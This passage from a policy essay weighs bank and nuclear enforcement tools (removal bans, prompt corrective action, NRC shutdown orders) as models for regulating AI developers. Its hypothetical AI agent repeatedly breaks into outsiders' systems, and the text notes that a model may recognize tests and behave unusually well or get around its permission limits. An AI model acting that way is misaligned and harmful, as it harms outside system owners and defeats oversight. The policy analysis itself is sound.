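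The ban's severity may discourage its use. In *Kim v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1994), the Ninth Circuit vacated a banker's lifetime ban. The judges agreed that the banker had been careless but thought a permanent ban too "draconian" for minor violations, according to American Banker's *Federal appeals panel overturns OTS ban of former California banker*. Lin recommends graded bans that limit how long a person stays out, which jobs they may hold or how large a bank they may work for. In 1985 the Federal Reserve still issued some bans of two or three years.

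### The nuclear rule on deliberate misconduct

The NRC can also bar individuals, including contractors' employees, from the work it licenses. Under a 1991 rule, the person's conduct must have caused a license holder to violate an NRC requirement, or would have done so if undetected. The person must also have acted intentionally, knowing that the act would cause a violation or that it broke the company's procedures. The NRC does not have to prove loss or personal gain. Its bans usually last a fixed number of years, and it can make them effective immediately.

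Proving that a manager knew a statement was false can be difficult. In 2006 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred David Geisen, an engineering manager at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, for five years over false statements about the reactor's condition. A jury convicted him of a related crime, but an NRC licensing board overturned the ban in 2009, and the commission upheld that decision the next year. The jury could convict Geisen if he had deliberately avoided learning the truth, but the NRC's rule required actual knowledge.

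This rule would not apply to the example firm's chief executive, because no regulation required a suspension. The bank standard is more flexible, since an executive can show disregard for safety without breaking a specific rule.

A little-noticed part of the bank statute lets the agency seek to remove an officer without proving harm or disregard if the officer knows that someone at the bank has broken certain money-laundering laws. The agency must consider whether the officer took appropriate action to stop the violation or prevent another. This approach might suit AI better than requiring proof of harm or disregard. Congress could write a similar rule for an executive who knows that the company's agents have entered other people's systems without permission. The dispute would then be about how the executive responded, which is much easier to establish than a state of mind.

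### Disregard or a defensible judgment

If Congress instead copied the three-part bank test but counted harm to the public as well as to the company, the $30 million of damage would satisfy the effect requirement. Officials could call it an unsafe practice to keep selling the agent unchanged, so the case would mostly depend on culpability.

The chief executive knew that the agents had entered other people's systems three times in two months and that the employees responsible for judging the danger had asked for a suspension. Another intrusion within weeks was likely, and the firm could easily afford to stop for ten days. The chief executive had the power to stop the product and chose not to. In Russ Anderson's case, the OCC treated deliberately ignoring known risks as willful disregard, and it counted her failure to put effective controls in place as part of that.

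The chief executive would answer that safety staff advise and executives decide. The team asked for the most drastic remedy available, and a cautious team may ask for many suspensions that turn out to be unnecessary. Nobody has established that the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $600 billion catastrophe. Even if it does, a ten-day suspension would cost more than the expected harm, counting customers' losses as well as the firm's, so on those figures the refusal was correct. A regulator that removed executives because their safety staff had the better argument would in effect put the safety staff in charge.

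Refusing to suspend the agent is probably not enough on its own to justify removal, but it would be if the firm then changed nothing. Comparing inaction with a full suspension is a poor defense when the firm had less drastic options, such as limiting the agent to computers that the customer had listed. An executive who rejected the suspension but cut the agent's permissions the same week and wrote down the reasons would have made a defensible judgment, even if it later proved wrong. An executive who left the agent as it was would find the decision much harder to defend after a fourth intrusion, and by then officials could argue that the disregard was continuing.

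### Founders who choose their successors

Removing an executive achieves little if that person can choose the replacement. Suppose the example firm's chief executive is also its founder and owns 15% of the shares, each with ten votes, while every other share has one. The founder then has about 64% of the votes (1.5 ÷ 2.35) and can elect a board that will appoint a loyal successor. Such arrangements are common in technology. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has long held a majority of the votes at Meta.

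Under bank law, a banned person may not vote for a director of any insured bank or use anyone else's proxy. If an AI law copied that rule, the other shareholders would elect the example firm's board. The law would also have to cover shares that the founder had passed to a relative or a trust. The rule would be harder to apply to founders who vote through a company, as Anthropic's do. The industry-wide bank ban applies to a company only if the agency specifically finds that it should, and a ban on one founder would leave the others free to direct the company's votes.

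The other shareholders might still want the same strategy, because they profit from the agent too, and the existing directors may have approved the decision to keep selling the agent. If an agency suspends every director of a national bank, the Comptroller can appoint temporary ones, but doing the same at an AI developer would be close to a government takeover. Officials who distrust the whole board would usually do better to issue an order restricting the agent, since the order would bind whoever runs the company.

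### Scarce knowledge and rival employers

A bank can usually find another experienced banker, but the person removed from a frontier AI developer may be one of the few who understand how the company trains its models, and might be the best person to fix the fault. The law firm Davis Polk raised a similar concern about a bill that would make senior bankers easier to remove, arguing that healthy banks would find it harder to manage their talent. For AI, a narrower ban could help by letting a founder continue to do research but have no say over which products the company releases or what safeguards those products need. Officials would have to watch for informal influence, because employees may keep deferring to a founder who still works at the company.

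Staff may also leave with the person who is removed. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered him a job within days, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to join him there. He returned as OpenAI's chief executive less than a week after his dismissal. A legal ban on employing him would have prevented Microsoft from hiring him only if it had applied to Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

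A ban from banking has a clear boundary because it covers every insured institution. A law could define the AI industry by the computing power a company uses, but a banned founder could start or invest in a company too small to be covered. Foreign employers are harder to control. Since 2022, US export rules have required Americans to get a license before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, and Congress could create a similar restriction for people banned from AI. It would be hard to enforce against a founder who was not American and was willing to leave. If that founder joined a foreign laboratory with weaker safeguards, the ban might increase the danger.

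### A veto or a signature

A regulator could leave the chief executive in place and require the firm to appoint a safety officer with the power to halt a product. At the example firm, this would have settled the dispute in the safety team's favor without anyone proving disregard. The officer would need protection, since a chief executive who can fire the officer can avoid the veto. The regulator could require the board to notify it before dismissing the officer, and the officer's pay should not depend on sales.

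Wells Fargo had a risk officer for its retail bank, and the OCC found that she had played down the problem instead of challenging it. That finding carries much less weight since the agency settled, but a company can still appoint someone too agreeable to challenge it. An officer may also veto too much, since the public will blame the officer for an accident but will not notice the sales that a veto prevented. The veto could expire after two weeks unless the board or the regulator extended it. For the example firm's agent, that would limit the cost of a mistaken veto to $560 million in lost earnings.

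Making executives personally certify their company's conduct is less drastic than removing them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives and finance chiefs of public companies must certify their financial reports, and anyone who willfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison. An executive at an AI company could certify every quarter that the company had reported all known incidents, and that the executive had read and answered each unresolved objection from the safety team.

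The certified statements are about the past, so investigators can check them. A certificate that a product is "safe" would be much less useful because it is a prediction, and an executive who was wrong could claim to have believed it. Certification would not have stopped the example firm's agent, since the chief executive could truthfully have certified the refusal, but officials would have learned of the refusal within three months. Had the chief executive lied, that would have been personal dishonesty, which meets the culpability requirement without any debate about disregard.

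### What happens to the written record

The threat of removal could influence executives in a way that fines do not. If the example firm is worth $300 billion, the founder's 15% stake is worth $45 billion, and a penalty the size of Stumpf's would take about 0.04% of it. Losing control of the company would matter far more. But the threat deters executives only if they believe a regulator will carry it out, and the Federal Reserve's record gives the head of a large bank little reason to believe that. Regularly imposing two-year bans would probably deter more than rarely imposing lifetime ones.

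A credible threat of removal may make the evidence for it harder to obtain, because that evidence would come largely from the company's internal messages. The OCC relied on email chains to prove that Russ Anderson knew employees were cheating to meet their sales goals. If a written request for a suspension can end the chief executive's career, the next chief executive may ask the safety team to raise its concerns in person, or to send them only through lawyers so that the company can claim they are confidential. Engineers would then also lose the record of a fault and might repeat it.

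The OCC found that Russ Anderson should have known the risks even if she did not, so executives cannot count on ignorance as a defense. That gives them a reason to stay informed, but no reason to keep records. An AI law could require the safety team to record each request for a suspension and the chief executive to answer in writing, and it could make a missing record a violation in itself. A reasoned refusal should then count in the executive's favor, even if it turned out to be wrong. Otherwise the safest course for an executive would be to approve every request or prevent the team from making any.

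Safety staff might respond by objecting to everything, to protect themselves if something went wrong. A chief executive who overruled 200 routine objections a year could miss the one that mattered, and a regulator reading them later would struggle to tell which should have stood out. The team could rank its objections by severity and request suspension in only a few cases. At the example firm, a single request for suspension after three intrusions would be hard to overlook.

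## Setting consequences in advance

An official with the power to restrict a product or remove an executive can still decide to wait. Prompt corrective action limits that choice, because its restrictions apply whether or not a bank's supervisor would have chosen them. A similar rule could bind a developer as rich as the example firm, but it would need a measure of dangerous conduct that works at least as well as capital does for a bank's finances.

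### Why Congress limited supervisors' discretion

Between 1980 and 1994, 1,617 American banks and 1,295 savings institutions closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Supervisors had let many failing institutions carry on in the hope that they would recover. Deposit insurance made this dangerous, because the owners of a nearly insolvent bank could gamble with insured deposits, keep the winnings and leave the losses to the insurance fund.

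In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve, 2011), examiners recalled that it was hard in those years to persuade a profitable bank's managers, or the examiners' own superiors, that trouble lay ahead.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 troubled banks and concluded in its 1991 report *Bank Supervision* that supervisors should have used stronger measures in 37 cases. GAO proposed a series of "tripwires" that would each force supervisors to act. The earliest would respond to unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy. Supervisors objected that they needed discretion and that nobody could reduce the quality of a bank's management to a number.

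Congress created prompt corrective action in December 1991 and tied it to capital. In a companion provision, it told supervisors to set standards for other matters, including numerical ones for earnings and asset quality that could trigger action against banks that still looked healthy. But Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards in 1994, and supervisors issued broad guidelines instead, which largely removed that trigger.

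### Five categories and a 90-day deadline

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets at the values in its books and paid its debts. Supervisors divide capital by total assets to get the leverage ratio. They also compare it with risk-weighted assets, a total in which government bonds count for less than business loans. Supervisors define capital in several ways. Common equity tier 1 is mainly ordinary shareholders' money, tier 1 adds some preferred stock, and total capital adds certain long-term debts.

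Section 1831o of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* creates five categories and leaves most of the exact ratios to the supervisors. The ratios below come from the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2022), a chapter of its enforcement manual. A bank must meet every ratio to be in one of the top two categories, and missing one is enough to put it in a lower category.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity tier 1 | Leverage ratio | What becomes mandatory |
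|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | Nothing extra |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | No deposits through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital, generally within 45 days; limits on growth; approval for acquisitions, branches and new business |
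| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | As above; no bonuses or raises for senior executives without approval; at least one further measure |
| Critically undercapitalized | – | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | As above; a receiver or conservator within 90 days, or a documented alternative |

The further measures include selling new shares, merging with another bank, ending a risky activity and replacing directors or executives.

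Suppose a bank has $10 billion in assets and $9.4 billion in debts, mostly deposits, so its capital is $600 million and its leverage ratio is 6%. Assume also that all its capital is tangible equity and that the other ratios never put it in a lower category.

The bank loses $150 million on bad loans. Its capital falls to $450 million and its leverage ratio to 4.6%, which makes it adequately capitalized. Another $100 million of losses brings the ratio down to 3.6%. The bank must now stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan. It could return to 4% by raising about $42 million from investors, or by selling $1 billion of assets and using the proceeds to repay debt.

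If the bank instead loses $80 million more, the ratio is 2.8%, and the supervisor must choose at least one of the further measures. A final loss of $90 million leaves $180 million of capital, or 1.9% of assets, and starts the 90-day period. Before that period ends, the supervisor must appoint a receiver or conservator, or take some other action that the FDIC agrees would work better. That alternative lapses after 90 days unless the supervisor justifies it again. If the bank is still at this level on average in the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it got there, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

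On paper, the bank could still repay everyone when it closed. Real banks were usually in much worse condition than their books suggested.

### Treating a healthy bank as a weaker one

Under section 1831o(g), a supervisor can move a bank to a lower capital category because of its conduct, even if it has plenty of capital. The supervisor must either find that the bank is in an unsafe condition or deem it to be engaging in an unsafe practice. It can do the latter if the bank received a poor rating for management, earnings, liquidity or asset quality in its last examination and has not corrected the weakness.

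This part of the law comes closest to fitting a solvent AI developer, but it has little effect on the strongest banks. The supervisor can treat a bank as if it were only one category lower. A well-capitalized bank is then treated as adequately capitalized, which mainly restricts its use of brokered deposits and the interest it can offer. The equivalent for the example firm would be losing access to a source of money it does not need. The consequences are more serious for an adequately capitalized bank, because the supervisor can limit its growth and require approval for new business.

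The procedure is also slow. Under the FDIC's rules, the bank normally has at least 14 days to respond, a hearing can take place up to 30 days after the bank asks for one, and the agency can take another 60 days to decide.

Supervisors have rarely used this power. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) reported that the OCC had used it twice since 1992 and that the other three agencies had never used it. The inspectors general also counted two uses, both by the OCC, one of which was to dismiss a bank's managers. If these were the same two cases, no agency used the power in the first years of the financial crisis. Supervisors told GAO that they preferred cease-and-desist orders, which can address several problems at once and do not depend on a capital category. They may therefore have acted against unsafe conduct by other means, and the lack of use suggests that an optional downgrade adds little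 to the powers they already have.

The First National Bank of Keystone grew fast on risky home loans and kept inaccurate books. The Treasury's inspector general found that the OCC could have downgraded the bank after an examination in late 1997 and restricted its brokered deposits about six months earlier than it did. But the bank deliberately broke the restrictions when they came in June 1998, so acting earlier might have achieved little.

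### What happened in the financial crisis

Prompt corrective action had its first severe test after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) tracked every bank that became undercapitalized or failed between January 2006 and September 2010, tested whether other financial measures would have predicted the failures, and surveyed experts about possible reforms.

During that time 569 banks became undercapitalized. Of these, 270 failed, each at a cost to the insurance fund, and 46 dissolved at little or no cost to it. At the end of the period 223 were still in trouble, and only 30, about one in 19, were open and had recovered.

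The typical loss to the fund was 27.7% of a failed bank's assets. At the bank in the example, that would be about $2.7 billion, although its books still showed $180 million of capital. Another 25 banks failed without ever becoming undercapitalized, and the typical loss on those was 29.1%. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that prompt corrective action might have reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

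GAO concluded that capital falls too late to give a useful warning. At the start of 2008, bad loans and repossessed property made up 4.5% of assets at the banks that later failed, compared with 1.3% at similar healthy banks. Many banks also fell too fast for a gradual response. The inspectors general reviewed 108 failed banks that had gone through the process and found that only 22 passed through all three undercapitalized categories. Twenty dropped straight from one of the top two categories to the bottom one.

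These figures probably understate the rule's benefits because they cannot include banks that stayed out of trouble by holding extra capital to avoid the restrictions. FDIC officials told GAO that banks often do this. The deadline for closing critically undercapitalized banks also worked. Supervisors closed 105 of 117 such banks within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days, whereas in the 1980s they might have waited years.

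A better warning alone would not have been enough. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than 80% had been on a supervisor's watch list in the two years before they failed, and the typical bank failed 631 days after going on the list. In many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or did so only in the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalized.

### Silicon Valley Bank

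Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198% between 2019 and 2021, compared with a median of 33% at 19 similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. Federal Reserve officials told GAO that the bank had three times as many open supervisory concerns as the average bank in its group.

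None of this triggered prompt corrective action because, as GAO later pointed out, the bank's capital measures were still strong in 2022. GAO found that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rated the bank satisfactory until that year. The Reserve Bank downgraded it in June and began work on an enforcement action over the summer, but had not finished when the bank failed on March 10, 2023. The FDIC estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion.

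The Federal Reserve's written guidance on when to take stronger action required examiners to consider the number of open concerns but set no threshold. GAO thought clearer criteria might have led to faster action. It also urged Congress to add triggers based on matters such as poor management and exposure to interest rates.

GAO had made a similar proposal in 1991. A 2010 law required the Federal Reserve to write rules for early intervention at large banking groups, based on more than a group's capital levels. The Federal Reserve proposed a version in 2012 but never completed it. As of February 2026 Congress had not acted on the latest proposal, and in August 2026 Federal Reserve staff told GAO that they were still reviewing their own procedures. Automatic triggers for AI are likely to be hard to pass too, and could easily be weakened afterwards.

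### What to measure at an AI developer

A developer's closest equivalent to a capital ratio compares the harm its model could do, whether misused or acting on its own, with how well its safeguards prevent that harm. Outside testers could measure how often an agent breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network with the safeguards off, then attack the safeguards and record how often they fail. This is the only measure here that can give a warning about a product before it harms anyone.

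The hardest trigger to get right is one based on tests of a developer's safeguards. If the safeguards block 99% of attempts, an attacker who tries 200 independent variations would still have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Testers would therefore have to report how long a determined attacker needs to get through, as well as the percentage of attempts blocked. A developer could also train its model to pass a known test, and a model that recognizes a test might behave unusually well. Secret tests that change often would make it harder to train for the test, but would help much less with a model that recognizes it is being tested.

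Serious incidents are easier to count, once the law has defined them. But like capital, they reflect failures that have already happened, and a developer can lower the count by monitoring its agents badly or by blaming customers for what the agents did. A count is also harder on large firms, since a company with ten times as many users may have ten times as many incidents. It is still a better trigger than a rate per user, because the harm to outsiders depends on how many incidents occur.

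Overdue repairs may be the most practical measure. To track them, a supervisor needs only the date each fault was found, the repair deadline and proof of the repair. An overdue repair gives warning only after someone has found the fault, but that may still be before the next accident. Developers could cheat by recording fewer faults or marking faults as repaired when they aren't, so an outside tester should confirm each serious repair. Bank supervisors have begun to use a similar measure. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider stronger action when a bank has not corrected a serious concern by the end of an examination cycle. GAO found that under this guidance, examiners would have had to consider such action as early as 2019 for Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

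The share of a developer's research done by AI is a much worse trigger. The share matters because a company whose models improve their successors may advance faster than its staff can check the results, and California's advisers have proposed a cap on such work. But there is no agreement on what to measure. An AI might write 90% of the code while people choose every experiment, or write half of it and choose the experiments too. If the law counted hours or lines of code, a company could assign people to approve changes they had not read. Officials could instead ask how many changes to models and safeguards took effect before a person had tested them. Developers should report that number, but it is too new to trigger automatic penalties.

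### A four-step rule

The table below combines the three most usable measures. A serious incident is one in which a product enters an outsider's computer without permission or causes at least $1 million of damage to outsiders. A serious fault is one that could lead to such an incident. As with bank capital rules, a single bad result is enough to trigger consequences, so a firm cannot make up for repeated intrusions with a good test score.

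| Step | What puts the firm there | What follows automatically |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One serious incident in 90 days, or a serious fault still open after 30 days | The firm explains the cause within 10 days and submits a repair plan within 20 |
| 2 | Two serious incidents in 90 days, or a serious fault still open after 60 days | The product takes no new customers, and outside testers examine it |
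| 3 | Three serious incidents in 90 days, a serious fault still open after 90 days, or testers who defeat the safeguards on a dangerous capability | Within 24 hours, the product can act only on systems that the customer has listed. The firm releases no new agents and pays senior executives no bonuses |
| 4 | Another serious incident after the step 3 limits take effect | The product goes offline within 24 hours for 10 days, and stays offline if testers can still make it break in |

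If the example firm's three incidents happened on days 10, 35 and 60, it would reach steps 1, 2 and 3 on those days. The testers would have started work 25 days before the third intrusion and might have prevented it. If the limits at step 3 halved the agent's earnings, the firm would lose $20 million a day. Officials would not have to prove that the chief executive was reckless or estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the firm's $60 billion of cash would not affect which step applied.

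A fourth intrusion would take the agent offline for ten days. This would cost the firm and its customers a combined $667 million or so, far more than the $10 million of damage from a typical incident. The shutdown is reasonable only if the intrusion is a sign of something worse. It probably would be, because it would show that the agent could get around limits designed to prevent such intrusions.

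The thresholds are invented, and any real ones would sometimes be wrong. If incidents occur at random, a fairly careful firm that averages one a quarter would have three or more in about 8% of quarters. A firm that averages 4.5, the example firm's rate so far, would have fewer than three in about 17%. Requiring four incidents instead of three would cut the false alarms to 2% but raise the missed cases to 34%. GAO described the same trade-off for banks. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does, and three seems better here because step 3 only restricts the product.

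The supervisor should also be able to move a firm down one step for conduct that the measures miss, as section 1831o(g) allows for banks. At the example firm, the chief executive's refusal to suspend the agent could justify a downgrade if the firm had done nothing else to prevent another intrusion. The downgrade would have to bring a real restriction within days, or supervisors would probably ignore the power, as bank supervisors have.

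### The AI Kill Switch Act and developers' own thresholds

The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, also lists graduated measures. Officials would have to consider requiring developers to be technically able to slow a system down, limit who can use it, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, shut it down or switch customers to an earlier version. The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing power.

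Developers would have to be ready to use these measures on evidence of a "credible risk", before any incident. But the bill does not specify which evidence would trigger which measure, and officials would have to consider the graduated approach but not adopt it. The list is still useful, especially the switch to an earlier version, which could keep customers working while the developer repaired the new one. Switching would help at the example firm only if the earlier agent stayed within its permissions.

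Developers' own safety frameworks set levels, but no outside authority enforces them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needed adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needed them during development. Anthropic also ties stricter protection to greater capability. In May 2025 it applied its stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

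But a company that sets its own thresholds can change them. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable in a competitive market, but it lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's rules. California's SB 53 still lets developers choose their own thresholds. These thresholds mostly concern a model's capabilities, so three intrusions by the example firm's agent might not trigger anything. An automatic rule for AI would have to combine the developers' idea of levels with measures like those in the bill, and have an outside supervisor check both.

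### Automatic rules or discretion

The case for automatic rules rests mainly on how officials behave when they have a choice. Bank supervisors met the closure deadline in 105 of 117 cases, but used their optional power to downgrade a bank only about twice in 18 years. The comparison is imperfect, because they had other ways to deal with unsafe conduct and no real alternative to closing a failed bank. Still, hundreds of failing banks had been on watch lists for a long time. A mandatory rule also protects officials from pressure. If politicians or owners told state bank regulators to wait, the regulators could reply that federal law gave them no choice.

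Officials could also turn against a developer, as a judge found they had against Anthropic. They would have less room to punish a company they disliked if the same number of incidents led to the same consequence for every developer. The company would also know in advance what another incident would lead to and could be more careful, much as banks hold more capital than they are required to.

In defending discretion, the Federal Reserve told GAO that specific criteria could leave examiners unable to respond to new risks. This objection is stronger for AI than for banking. A threshold written for today's agents may be useless for next year's, and a model might have a hidden dangerous ability without causing any incidents. Rules can also force many companies to act at once. One banking group complained that prompt corrective action makes a downturn worse by stopping banks from using their capital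 when they most need it. If several developers' agents shared a flaw, an automatic rule could take all of them offline on the same day, including those that hospitals and power companies relied on.

Automatic penalties also give a firm a reason to hide incidents. If a third incident brings 30 days of limits that cost $20 million a day, reporting it costs the example firm $600 million. Suppose the firm has a one-in-four chance of being caught if it stays silent, and would then face the same limits plus an added penalty. Silence is cheaper on average unless the added penalty exceeds $1.8 billion, which is what the agent earns in 45 days. The consequences would therefore have to be much harsher for a concealed incident than for a reported one.

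A rule can set a minimum and still leave room for judgment. In a report cited by GAO, the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, accepted that fixed rules can miss unusual risks but argued that they guarantee a basic level of compliance. For AI developers, the restrictions at each step could be that minimum, and the supervisor could always go further. To delay or soften a restriction, for example to keep a hospital's systems running, the supervisor would have to publish its reasons and renew the decision every 30 days. Bank law's 90-day deadline similarly lets officials wait if they keep justifying the delay in writing.

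## Ordering an immediate shutdown

The four-step rule takes the example firm's agent offline only after a fourth serious incident. An official who fears that the next failure could be a disaster needs a way to stop the product sooner. US nuclear regulators have had such a power since 1962 and can order a reactor shut down before holding the hearing.

### What an NRC order must contain

Under *Orders* (10 CFR 2.202), the NRC must state the violations or hazardous conditions that justify an order, the action it proposes and the date the order takes effect. The license holder has 20 days to answer under oath, admitting or denying each charge, and can demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may harm can also ask for a hearing.

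A license holder can normally contest an NRC order before it takes effect. But the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was willful, and it must give its reasons. A willful violation is enough even if the danger is not urgent. Officials could use willfulness as a ground against the example firm only if a law had made it illegal to keep selling the agent.

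A regulator can issue an order that takes effect immediately without closing the plant. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were carrying out routine shutdowns by inserting control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction, one at a time at emergency speed. The NRC's *Order Modifying License Effective Immediately* changed the terms of the plant's license and required the owner to review its safety procedures.

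A license holder can challenge an order's immediate effect by filing a motion arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and not on adequate evidence, and must attach affidavits or other proof. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then has five days to respond, and a presiding officer decides, generally within 15 days. The NRC's *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015) explains that adequate evidence must be reliable, relevant and substantial but need not show that the charge is more likely true than not. The staff bears the burden of persuading the officer, although the license holder has to produce evidence first.

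The plant stays shut in the meantime because the officer has no power to suspend the order. Even if the license holder wins the motion, the ruling has no effect until the commissioners act on it. The license holder therefore bears nearly all the cost of a mistaken order. Losing the agent for 15 days would cost the example firm $600 million.

### Peach Bottom, 1987

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a report that control room operators at Peach Bottom had been sleeping on duty. Two days later, the allegation reached a vice president of the plant's owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. In a memo reproduced with Gallo's *Enforcement History* (1987), he told managers to suspend anyone who appeared to be asleep and to recommend firing them.

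NRC investigators interviewed staff over the weekend. On March 31 the NRC gave the company 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already down for refueling and had to stay down. The order took effect as soon as the NRC issued it, as the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission noted that summer.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), over at least five months control room staff had at times slept or neglected their duties, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The NRC found that shift supervisors and the managers above them either had known and condoned this, or should have known and stopped it. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, added that operators had played video games and had sometimes left the control room area unattended.

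The NRC closed the plant instead of just disciplining the operators because of its finding against management. The company could have replaced every sleeping operator within weeks, but the same managers would have supervised the new ones.

The NRC had also warned those managers repeatedly. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator who appeared to be asleep. The NRC met with the company and asked how it would prevent a repetition, but took no enforcement action. A year later it criticized a "complacent" attitude to procedures at the plant and fined the company $200,000 after operators withdrew a control rod out of sequence. The NRC's top staff official then wrote to the company's chairman about the pattern.

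By Gallo's list, the NRC proposed six fines totaling $485,000 between March 1983 and February 1987. The shutdown cost the company $58 million in 1987 alone, or about $210,000 a day. The six fines together equaled the cost of about two days of closure, so it is not surprising that they had changed little.

The inspectors' judgment of Peach Bottom's managers was a better guide than the number of violations, which might not have singled out the plant. The Government Accountability Office's *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed* compared Peach Bottom with other plants and found that it had lower performance ratings than 15 of them but more inspection violations than only five.

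The company's chairman told staff on April 3 that restarting would probably take months. It took two years, largely because the NRC would not accept superficial fixes. The company submitted its first plan in August 1987, blaming poor leadership at the plant, slow training of new operators, an outdated culture and slowness at headquarters. In October the NRC replied that the company had not explained why it had failed to find its problems, or how its proposed changes would address their causes. The company reorganized its nuclear business and submitted a new plan in two parts, in November and February. The chairman and the president both retired in March 1988.

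In August 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed fining the Philadelphia Electric Company $1.25 million and most of the operators $500 to $1,000 each. That October it approved the company's revised restart plan in its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). The NRC had considered revoking the operators' licenses, but it let those who had completed retraining continue because they had been candid, their experience was useful, and the managers bore much of the blame.

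In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to lift the order, though the company still had to complete a technical checklist before running the plant at full power. The chairman, Lando Zech, told the company, "We will be watching you very closely," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The shutdown had cost the company roughly $250 million, about 200 times its final fine.

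The NRC acted a week after the first report, on evidence from a few days of interviews. Its investigators did not finish their full report, which supported the original finding, until December. If the NRC had waited for that report, the same crews might have worked night shifts for another eight months.

### The five reactors of March 1979

On March 13, 1979, the NRC ordered five reactors to shut down within 48 hours: two at Surry in Virginia and one each at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, FitzPatrick in New York and Maine Yankee. Its 1987 order to shut down Peach Bottom was therefore not its first, although *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*, from TMIA, a group that monitors nuclear plants in Pennsylvania, calls it the only one the NRC ever issued. Peach Bottom appears to have been the first plant the NRC closed because of how the plant's staff behaved.

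The five reactors had not had an accident, and their operators had not been asleep. The engineering firm that designed them had used a computer program to calculate how much an earthquake would strain the pipes. An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once, and the program added the resulting loads with their plus and minus signs, so they could partly cancel out. Loads of +3 and −4 units, for example, came to only 1 unit. Engineers normally square such loads, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 5. The program could therefore make a pipe look much safer than it was.

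Nobody knew whether any of the pipes would break, but the calculation meant to show they would hold was unreliable. The NRC ordered new calculations, and most of the reactors were running again within months.

This case is closer to an AI shutdown than Peach Bottom is, because one error in shared software affected several plants on the same day. All copies of an AI agent share one model, so a serious flaw in one is probably in all of them.

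### The order that the NRC never issued

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came close to ordering a shutdown of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but negotiated instead. In 2001 inspectors at another plant found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC wanted plants with similar designs to inspect their tubes by December 31. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, asked to wait until it closed the plant for refueling at the end of March. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order in November but did not issue it, and the two sides agreed that the plant would shut down on February 16, 2002.

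In March, workers repairing the tubes found a hole in the lid. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The plant stayed closed for two years.

Officials did not know about the hole when they decided to wait. They were worried about cracks and had a technical case that the plant could run safely for a few more weeks. But the inspection they postponed would have uncovered the hole. A shutdown is sometimes worth ordering because it allows an inspection, even if officials cannot yet prove that anything is badly wrong.

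The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision, and that staff had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, staff demanded much more than the adequate evidence the law required. Officials can still hesitate to issue an order that would cost a company a lot of money, even when the law lets them act on modest evidence.

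### Seven days under the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue orders through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. An order could require a full shutdown or cut off particular users.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text, the developer would have to preserve the model weights and the system's operating data, warn operators and users about the order, and confirm that it had obeyed, all as soon as practicable. Officials would then check compliance, for example by inspecting the site.

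Preserving the weights makes sense because investigators need the model to find out what went wrong, and the developer can restart the system if the order proves to be a mistake. But someone can steal stored weights, or a careless employee can run them again, and the bill includes no rules on how to store them.

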